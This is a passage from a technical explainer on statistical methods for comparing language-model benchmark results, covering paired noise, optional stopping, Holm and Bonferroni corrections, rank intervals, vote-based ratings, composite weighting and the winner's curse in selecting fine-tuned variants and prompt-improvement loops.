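A test of a given length can therefore detect smaller differences between closely related models than between unrelated ones. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from one change to a video question-answering system is better evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain from another change, because the first change altered fewer results.

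Zhuang and colleagues used the bound because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions. They compared four models with versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 changes in accuracy was 3.2 points, which is below the minimum detectable difference if 10% of questions are discordant and above it if only 5% are. Without the individual results, they couldn't tell which case applied.

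Some published comparisons use too few items to detect the differences they report. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item test of how well systems direct requests in twelve languages, reports that its five best systems are at most 2.8 points apart, while the smallest difference it can detect at a 1% significance level is 3.6 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, the smallest detectable difference can be as large as 34 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

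Kotawala applied the same reasoning to public leaderboards. He calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer items than it would need to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between small open models were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, since it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The MMLU-Pro gap between eighth and ninth place, for example, is unresolved even though its p-value is 0.008.

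For the 40 comparisons, an unpaired formula would have required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula includes the covariance and is paired. Kotawala also warns about general-purpose power calculators, some of which return a sample size for each of two separate groups. Multiplying that number by 1 minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives half the correct answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

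### Wang's measurements of noise

All these calculations depend on how noisy a comparison is. Wang measured this noise across many benchmarks in a study from December 2025, revised in October 2026. His *all-pairs* method uses every available model's results on each question in a benchmark. For every pair of models, it calculates the gap and the variance of the paired difference, then splits the variance into question noise and answer noise. It leaves out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is already clear which of those models is better. The study uses millions of answers, including about 1,000 per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

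For most benchmarks, the total noise is highly predictable from the models' accuracy. This leads to a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's own score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy, so most questions are either very easy or very hard. Each model's variance is p(1 − p), half of it question noise and half answer noise. In the paired difference, the question noise cancels and the two models' answer noise adds up, so the variance is again p(1 − p). The rule holds exactly when the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Across Anthropic's range of correlations, 0.3 to 0.7, the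 paired standard error falls from about 1.2 to 0.8 times that of one model. For A and B, the rule gives 1.9 points and the correct figure is 1.7.

The rule can fail badly for closely related models. In Kotawala's data, the third and fourth models on MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.99 and disagree on only 52 of 12,032 questions. Their paired standard error is 0.06 points, but the rule gives 0.42. Anyone comparing versions of one model should calculate the paired standard error from the item results.

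Wang also found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in a paired difference. For single models on the LeetCode problems, most of the noise came from the questions. Pairing can reverse this because it cancels the difficulty the models share but adds their answer noise together. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same.

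If answer noise dominates, averaging several answers per question makes a comparison much more powerful. In Wang's table for HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the uncertainty of a comparison from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The 11 points is roughly the 95% margin that the unpaired formula gives for two models scoring near 50% on 164 problems. By the rule of thumb, pairing alone would reduce that margin to about 7.7 points, so much of the improvement depends on averaging. In a comparison of training curves on SWE-bench, reducing the noise raised the z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5, which lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.0005. If the gap stayed the same, at least three quarters of the original variance must have been answer noise.

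The variance of the averaged differences is larger than the question noise, because an average of K answers still contains some answer noise. The excess is σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that not subtracting this excess produced a relative error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. An evaluator who estimates ω² from a pilot test should subtract the excess.

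All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the findings may not hold for refusal rates or other behaviour. The study also doesn't account for clusters. It reports that when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their results are nearly independent and the noise is higher than the rule predicts. Some models' answers also varied less than expected, probably because of faulty settings, which shifted noise from answers to questions.

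A significant difference between two trained models also doesn't show that one training method is better. Wang compared models whose training differed only in the random seed. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, and on HellaSwag fewer did. Researchers need several training runs of each method to compare them.

### Stopping when the gap looks significant

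The p-values and sample sizes above assume that the evaluator fixed the number of items in advance. In practice, results arrive in batches, and evaluators may stop as soon as one model is significantly ahead. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) uses website experiments to explain why this produces more false findings. Suppose two versions of a site are equally good and the experimenter tests the difference after 200 observations and again after 500. Some gaps that are significant at 200 would no longer be significant at 500, but an experimenter who stops at 200 reports them as real differences. Other gaps first become significant at 500, so the overall chance of a false finding exceeds 5%.

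The chance of a false finding grows with the number of looks. In Miller's example, testing after each of 150 observations produces a false finding 26.1% of the time. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard with six equally accurate models and 200 looks. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% led to at least one false conclusion about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. Adding questions because the p-value is 0.06 causes the same problem, since it gives a borderline result another chance to become significant.

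The simplest remedy is to choose the number of items beforehand and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the evaluator can decide in advance when to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. Miller's table gives a threshold of 2.9% for one check before the final test and 1.0% for ten. The statistician Stuart Pocock developed this approach for clinical trials, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model evaluations.

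*Anytime-valid* tests let the evaluator check the results after every item. In Khosravi and Huo's version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each item, bets a fixed fraction λ of the current total that A will outscore B. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ when only A is right and by 1 − λ when only B is right. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect a profit, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare A better whenever the gambler has 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. With λ = 0.12, the results of A and B would leave the gambler with 1.12⁴⁰ × 0.88³⁰, or about 2 units. Khosravi and Huo's full method averages over several values of λ, since the best one depends on the unknown gap between the models.

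This freedom requires more data. In Kotawala's simulations of two real comparisons, an anytime-valid test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items as a fixed test planned for 80% power, though it found the difference at least 97% of the time. On a fixed benchmark, the items must come in random order, because an early lead on a test sorted by subject may only reflect the first subject. The savings are smallest when the models are close. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, telling such models apart can take almost the whole benchmark.

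Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping when the gap is significant, because the width hardly depends on which model is ahead. Arviv and colleagues used this rule to estimate single models' scores to within 2.5 points and saved 80% of the evaluation cost on a leaderboard of models that process images. The evaluator still needs to set a minimum number of items, because the usual interval can be far too narrow in a small sample. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian version of the rule. Given the prior, a posterior means the same thing whatever made the evaluator stop. But someone who stops once the posterior favours one model strongly enough will still report a difference between equally good models more often than someone who checks the results only once.

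### Whether a significant gap is large enough to matter

With enough data, any nonzero gap between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang gives an example with 100 true/false questions, where one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. About 375 answers per question from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point gap. The gap might still have no practical value, because a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100%.

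Arviv and colleagues note that a gain of 0.1 points may not justify replacing a model even if it is statistically significant. An evaluator should decide in advance on the smallest gap that would change the decision and compare the whole interval with it. The seventh and eighth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.91 points, with a paired interval of 0.5 to 1.3. The whole interval is above 0.4, so it is strong evidence for someone who would switch models for an improvement of that size, but not for someone who needs a full point, even though the p-value is 7 in a million.

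The test can include such a margin. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) ranks one model above another only if the evidence shows a lead greater than a stated amount. This takes more items. If A's true lead over B is 2 points, showing that the lead exceeds 1 point takes about 11,000 items, while showing that it exceeds zero takes 2,740, because the difference to detect is 1 point instead of 2.

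A gap can also matter without being statistically significant. The interval for A's lead over B extends to 5.3 points, so if a 3-point improvement would be worth paying for, this test neither establishes nor rules out an improvement of that size. The p-value of 0.28 also doesn't show that B is as good as A. To support that claim, the evaluator would have to set a margin and show that B is not worse than A by more than that margin.

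## Ranking many models and combining benchmarks

A leaderboard of K models contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine models. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models, and a reader who scans the leaderboard for significant gaps is in effect testing every pair.

When four equally good models are compared in pairs, the chance of at least one false finding in the six tests is about 20%. Mandujano Reyes got 19.2% in 2,000 simulated evaluations with 400 questions each. If the tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95ᵐ for m tests, or 26% for six. The actual chance is lower because A's comparisons with B, C and D all use A's answers, so false findings tend to occur together and more leaderboards have none. The table assumes that all the models are equally good and equally correlated with one another.

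| Models | Pairs | Chance of at least one false finding | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 15 | 37% | 0.0033 |
| 9 | 36 | 57% | 0.0014 |

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at a threshold of 0.05/m have at most a 5% chance of producing any false finding, however the tests are related. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction cut the rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

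Sture Holm's procedure from 1979 has the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

0.05 / (m − k + 1)

Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the earlier ones count as significant. Suppose six comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.0083 for all six, so only the first is significant. Holm's first four thresholds are 0.0083, 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first three are significant and the method stops at 0.03. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to do by hand.

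Both corrections make real differences harder to detect. If A and B were two of six models, a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs would raise their minimum detectable difference from 4.7 points to 6.3, and detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power would take about 5,000 questions instead of 2,740. A developer who decides beforehand to compare one new model with five older ones has only five tests to correct for. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences, may be more practical.

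### An overall test before the pairs

Another approach starts by asking whether the models differ at all. With K models and n shared questions, the *repeated-measures analysis of variance* calculates

F = [ n Σ_m (s̄_m − s̄)² / (K − 1) ] / [ Σ_m Σ_i (s_im − s̄_m − s̄_i + s̄)² / ((n − 1)(K − 1)) ]

where s_im is model m's score on question i, s̄_m is the model's average, s̄_i is the question's average over the models and s̄ is the overall average. The numerator measures how far apart the models' averages are. The denominator measures the variation left after removing differences between models and between questions, so it plays the same role as pairing. If the models are equally good, F is usually near 1. With two models, F is the square of the paired difference divided by its standard error.

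This single test gave a false finding in 5.2% of Mandujano Reyes's simulations. If it is significant, he recommends testing the pairs with a correction. The correction is still necessary because one very bad model can make the overall test significant almost every time, and the test then does nothing to limit false findings among the other models. Holm's procedure limits false findings on its own, so someone who cares only about particular pairs can skip the overall test.

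Tukey's test for comparing pairs of models is exact when every model answers every question and the errors are independent with equal variance. It is approximate when questions are clustered or answers are missing, and Mandujano Reyes suggests using the Holm or Bonferroni correction instead in those cases. For 0/1 scores, he also recommends checking the overall result with the Friedman test, which uses ranks.

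### Two reanalysed leaderboards

Mandujano Reyes applied these methods to six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The overall test found a significant difference among the models (p = 0.0005), while a version that ignored which questions the models shared gave weaker evidence (p = 0.013). Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. One of those three, Mistral-7B against Yi-6B, was no longer significant under a mixed model, where its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the threshold of 0.0033.

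Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores from the Llama 3 report. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9% on 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3).

These three gaps are weak evidence that the neighbours are tied. Their uncorrected p-values are roughly 0.02 to 0.03. After the other 33 pairs pass the corrected test, the smallest of these three p-values would have to be below 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and it is slightly above. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the results for individual questions weren't public, and he describes the count of three as an upper bound. If the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.3, the low end of the range Anthropic reports, a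 paired test would find all three gaps significant after the same correction.

### Intervals for ranks

A list numbered from 1 to 9 gives every model an exact place, even models the data can't separate. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses corrected pairwise tests to calculate an interval for each model's rank. Among M models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is M minus the number significantly worse. With Chandrahas's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would each have a rank interval of 1 to 2, and Llama 3 405B would be third.

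Correcting for one model's comparisons with the others is enough for a claim about that model if it was chosen in advance, but a claim about the whole list, or about whichever model came first, requires a correction for all the pairs. The reason, given in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), is that if the intervals for all the pairwise differences contain the true values, every ordering they establish is right, so every rank interval contains the true rank.

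The width of a rank interval also depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. In a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, they could tell all the models apart. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the gaps between models were the same but the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. As with clustered standard errors, subjects are the right unit only for claims about subjects that the test leaves out. For claims about new questions on the same subjects, the cluster is a question with all its wordings.

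### Leaderboards built from votes

Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead of an answer key. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena publishes rankings for text, code, images and agents, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models almost daily in October 2026.

Each vote compares only two models, so the site has to combine votes from many different pairings. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives model i a rating R_i and assumes that

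P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

The fitting software chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so it fixes the overall level by convention. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. In a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1126 and OpenAI's o3 1082, which implies that users would prefer Gemini about 56% of the time.

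A rating is an average over the prompts people typed, the people who voted and the models it was compared with. The models might rank in a different order on a programmer's prompts, so *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets ratings vary with the prompt. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) estimates a separate rating for each kind of task and labels each model as certainly in the top K, certainly outside it or unresolved.

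If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, the choice of opponents would affect only the precision of the ratings. But suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every match. If A mostly meets B, A's rating rises. A study described by the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when every model had the same number of comparisons. LMArena, as the company was then called, released its ranking code as Arena-Rank. The code reweights votes to treat models with fewer votes fairly, but one rating per model still can't describe a cycle like the one among A, B and C.

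### Intervals for ratings

Older versions of Arena's code calculated intervals by bootstrapping the votes. Arena-Rank instead uses a much faster formula that gives the variance of every rating and the covariance of every pair. As with two models' scores on the same questions, the standard error of the gap between two ratings depends on their covariance. The leaderboard shows only an interval for each model, so readers can't calculate that standard error from it.

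Arena also publishes a *rank spread*. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. This method doesn't correct for the number of models, but requiring two intervals not to overlap is already a strict test. If the intervals are equally wide and the ratings independent, it requires a p-value below 0.0056, about the threshold Bonferroni would set for nine comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated Holm-corrected rank intervals for 45 models in the public Arena data. About half were identical to the rank spreads, and the rest were generally wider, mostly by one or two places. GPT-4.1, for example, had a rank spread of 10 to 19 and a corrected interval of 9 to 20. Arena's method therefore works fairly well for 45 models, though the gap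 between its rank spreads and the corrected intervals would widen as the list grew. Neither method corrects for developers testing many private variants and publishing only the best.

Wang points out that any display with one error bar per model loses information about particular pairs. Suppose a benchmark includes two versions of one model and two versions of another. Versions of the same model mostly get the same questions right, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.5 points, while the difference between versions of different models has a standard error of 2 points. Four error bars can't represent both, because bars short enough for comparing versions of the same model are too short for comparing different models. Wang recommends publishing the standard error for every pair, which requires a table or a plot with one point per pair.

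Votes can also be clustered. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 groups of papers, and a judge model compared all six pairs of proposals in each group. The 1,200 comparisons aren't independent, because the six in a group share the same papers and four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals for the ratings 11% to 27% wider, equivalent to a design effect of 1.2 to 1.6. The order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

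That unanimity depends partly on the ratings excluding 250 comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the proposals or included a tie. Counting them as ties preserved the ranking, but awarding all of them to the lower-ranked model would have put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.2.

### Weighting by item or by task

Most headline scores combine several benchmarks, so they are averages of averages. *Item weighting* counts every question equally, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions has 100 times the influence of one with 100. *Task weighting* averages each benchmark and then averages the results, so every benchmark has the same influence and each question in a short benchmark counts for more than one in a long benchmark.

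The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 500 questions for models A and B consist of 400 on general knowledge and 100 on coding. On the knowledge questions, only A is right on 32 and only B on 12. On the coding questions, only A is right on 8 and only B on 18.

| | A | B | A's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (400 items) | 81% | 76% | 5 | 1.6 |
| Coding (100 items) | 56% | 66% | −10 | 5.0 |
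| Equal weight per item | 76% | 74% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Equal weight per task | 68.5% | 71% | −2.5 | 2.6 |

A leads if coding has less than a third of the weight, and B leads if it has more. Statistics can't determine the weight. Someone whose users ask for code 20% of the time should give coding a weight of 20%, even if the test has a different share of coding questions.

If the benchmarks have separate, independently drawn questions, the standard error of a weighted gap is

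SE = √( Σ w_k² SE_k² )

where w_k is the weight of benchmark k, the weights add up to 1, and SE_k is the paired standard error of the gap on that benchmark. With equal task weights, the coding test contributes 90% of the variance because it is short and the models often disagree on it. B's lead of 2.5 points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.7, so neither ordering in the table is significant. An evaluator who had planned to weight the tasks equally could have used 250 questions of each kind, which would have lowered the standard error from 2.6 points to about 1.9.

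Wang suggests a different way to combine benchmarks, which uses each one's z-score:

z = Σ w_k z_k / √( Σ w_k² )

Here the weights need not add up to 1. For A and B, the z-scores are 3.05 on knowledge and −2.0 on coding, and equal weights give a combined value of 0.74 in A's favour, although B has the higher task-weighted average. The gap on knowledge, the longer test, is only half the size of the gap on coding, but its z-score is larger because its standard error is smaller. Combined z-scores help decide whether a change to a model had a consistent effect across benchmarks, but they don't measure how much better one model is.

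### Composite indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely used composite. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Raschka lists category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4, which average to its total of 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model's best category score is about three times its worst.

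One of the nine evaluations produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and that rating can change later. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index, so later changes don't affect the official total. Totals still change between versions. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly, so scores from July and September aren't strictly comparable.

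Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights depend on how often each capability appears in real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to knowledge work done by agents and 25% to business knowledge. Weighting by frequency is better than weighting equally, at least for a buyer in that profession.

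Equal weights can also count the same ability twice. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so what they both measure gets a third of the total weight. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader down to fourth place. The correlation between the two benchmarks across models doesn't make their sampling errors correlated, so the standard error formula still applies.

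Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the draws when every set of weights was equally likely, and in 12% to 19% when the weights stayed closer to equal. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, so it would be a poor choice for someone who needs a model for mathematics.

Other composites are more stable. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by averaging nine measures. A language model judge scores six of them, so its scores make up 67% of the average. Giving the judged and calculated measures equal weight made only one pair of models change places, for a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.974. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run an online shop, the top four models keep their places when the weight on reliability rises from 20% to 40% and the weight on business results is reduced. Below them, Gemini 3.8 Flash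 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 with the original weights, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.619 to 0.608 with the new ones.

The order of models with close scores also depends on which questions a benchmark includes. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured particular model families. On four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of model pairs scoring within one point of each other changed order, 17 to 29 percentage points more than with comparable random selections. Across all pairs of models from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. A composite can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but it may not reliably identify the best model.

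### Carrying the uncertainty into the ranking

Epoch AI publishes lower and upper confidence limits for each model on its Capabilities Index, another composite. As with vote-based ratings, a comparison requires the uncertainty of the difference. For a weighted average, the formula above provides it. For a more complicated index, an evaluator can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random within each benchmark, keeping clusters whole and using the same draw for every model.
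2. Recalculate every model's composite score and the gap between every pair.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of each gap as its standard error.
4. Test the gaps with Holm's correction and count the significant ones to get each model's rank interval.

The range containing the middle 95% of a model's ranks across rounds can leave out some of its true ranks when models are tied. Two equally good models at the top both have a true rank of 1 to 2, but the range for whichever did better in the data may include only first place. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, such intervals contained all of a model's true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for intervals from corrected tests.

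The weights need separate treatment because they are chosen and have no sampling error. The evaluator can repeat the calculation under a few weightings that different users might reasonably want and show the rankings side by side.

Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a *prediction interval* for a model's rank on a task outside the composite, which none of these intervals describes. They calculate it from the model's rank intervals on the existing tasks, using a low quantile of the lower limits and a high quantile of the upper ones. It assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. More questions per task make each rank more certain but don't make the model's ranks more similar across tasks, so the prediction interval can stay wide however large the benchmarks are. The intervals they show for MMLU subjects guarantee only 45% coverage, and a higher guarantee would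 make them wider.

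## Choosing the best of several fine-tuned variants

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Repeating it with different data, settings or random seeds produces *variants* that behave slightly differently, and a developer preparing a release usually has several to choose from. The developer scores them all on the same questions, the *selection set*, and keeps the one with the highest average. This is sensible, but the chosen variant's score will be too high on average. This bias is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

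### The size of the winner's curse

Variant k's score is its true accuracy plus an error:

s̄_k = θ_k + e_k

For a variant chosen in advance, the error in its score averages zero. But a variant chosen for its high score probably has a positive error, because luck can raise a score.

Suppose ten variants all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer scores them on 200 items. Each score has a standard error (SE) of 3.24 points. The highest score is 70% plus the largest of the ten errors. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of K errors averages κ_K × SE, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws κ is 1.54, so the highest score averages about 75%, which is 5.0 points above the true accuracy.

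In practice, the variants' errors are partly the same because they answer the same questions. Each error then has a shared part c and a separate part η_k. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, which doesn't affect which one is highest, and c averages zero over repeated draws of the questions. Only the separate parts produce the curse. If ρ is the share of the error variance that the variants have in common, then

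expected excess = κ_K × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the excess in the example falls to 3.5 points. The table gives the excess in points for other numbers of variants, all with 70% accuracy on 200 items.

| Variants | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | 90% of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
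| 50 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of variants, and quadrupling the number of items halves it. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it. With ten independent variants, the 95% Wilson interval around the best score misses the true accuracy of 70% about 22% of the time. Both the curse and this miss rate concern generalised accuracy. If only the 200 items matter and each variant always gives the same answer to a given item, the best score is that variant's exact accuracy.

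Fine-tuned variants can share less of their sampling error than the correlation across all questions suggests. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared five fine-tuned variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The correlation between two variants was typically 0.90 across all the questions together, but 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two tests. The average had a lower correlation because GSM8K, with about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, contributed 91% of its sampling variance, and the variants agreed much less on GSM8K. A developer who ranked the variants by the average but used 0.90 in the formula would expect the winner's curse to be 32% of its size for independent errors, when it was actually 73%.

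### Shrinkage towards the group mean

When the variants truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the separate parts of their errors have a standard deviation of e. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate of a variant's accuracy moves its score towards the group mean m:

estimate = m + h × (s̄_k − m), where h = s² / (s² + e²)

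This is called *shrinkage*. The factor h is the share of the spread between scores that comes from real differences. To estimate e², an evaluator can compute the variance of the paired differences for each pair of variants, average these variances, halve the average, and divide by the number of items. s² is then the variance of the observed scores minus e², or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the ten scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the best is 75%. If half the error variance is shared, e² is about 5.2. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 9.0 leaves 3.8 for s², so h is about 0.42. The estimate for the winner is then 70 + 0.42 × 5, or about 72%. The winner is still worth choosing because its expected advantage over an average variant is about 2 points.

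If every variant answered the same items and has about the same error variance, shrinkage doesn't change their order. It helps when the developer wants to know whether the winner's gain justifies switching, or when some variants were scored on fewer items and need more shrinkage. It works best with many variants of a similar kind. With three or four, s² is very imprecise, and if one variant comes from a very different method, pulling its score towards the others can hide a real improvement. Shrinkage also doesn't remove error shared by all the variants, because an easy selection set raises the group mean too.

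### Loops that keep a change if it scores better

Some systems repeat the selection automatically. In each round, a language model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current version, the *incumbent*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much such loops overstate their progress.

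The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same for all 20 generations. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. Another 600 items per task formed a *held-out set*, which was not used to write or choose the instructions.

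Hu and Tang's noise model treats a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as its true gain plus a shared error and a separate one. The incumbent's own luck is in the shared error, because all four candidates face the same incumbent. On fresh items, the best candidate's gain is overstated on average by

(1 − h) × κ_K × √(s² + e²)

With no true differences between candidates, s and h are zero, and this becomes the formula for the ten variants.

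Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a single candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error. The loop keeps it only if its error exceeds one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is 1.53 standard errors, so a harmful change appears to be an improvement of about half a standard error. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but harmful proposals were common after that, and only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task.

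To test the model, Hu and Tang took the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs and estimated the noise from each loop's own results. The formulas assume fresh items, so the fair test uses the changes that a loop accepted in its first generation.

| Selection items | Changes accepted in generation 1 | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
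| 64 | 27 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 24 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The near-perfect match at 16 items is partly luck. The 95% interval for the average discrepancy runs from −3.4 to 4.0 points, and predictions for some individual settings were well off. The prediction was 7.0 points on Banking77, against 12.9 observed, and 5.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, against 1.9 observed. The evidence supports using the model for averages over many loops, but not for correcting a single result.

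Later changes were compared with an incumbent that had already won on the same 16 items. The measured gains of those accepted were 5.2 points too high, whereas the calculation that assumes fresh items gives 9.7. This may be because an incumbent that won partly by luck has an inflated score on those items, which a new change must beat to be accepted. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*, but their data don't establish it as the cause.

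The errors still accumulated. By the end of the runs, the incumbent's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when that set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

### Hypotheses that failed

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the main runs, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs of each rule.

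| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More selection items produce larger real gains | Supported on TREC (10.5 and 6.4 points more with 256 items than with 16), but not on GSM8K |
| More selection items reduce inflation | Supported in three settings; on Banking77 the drop was 10.5 points, with p = 0.058 |
| Loops with 16 items make the model worse on Banking77 | Not supported; four of eight runs lost accuracy, and the average change was −0.6 points |
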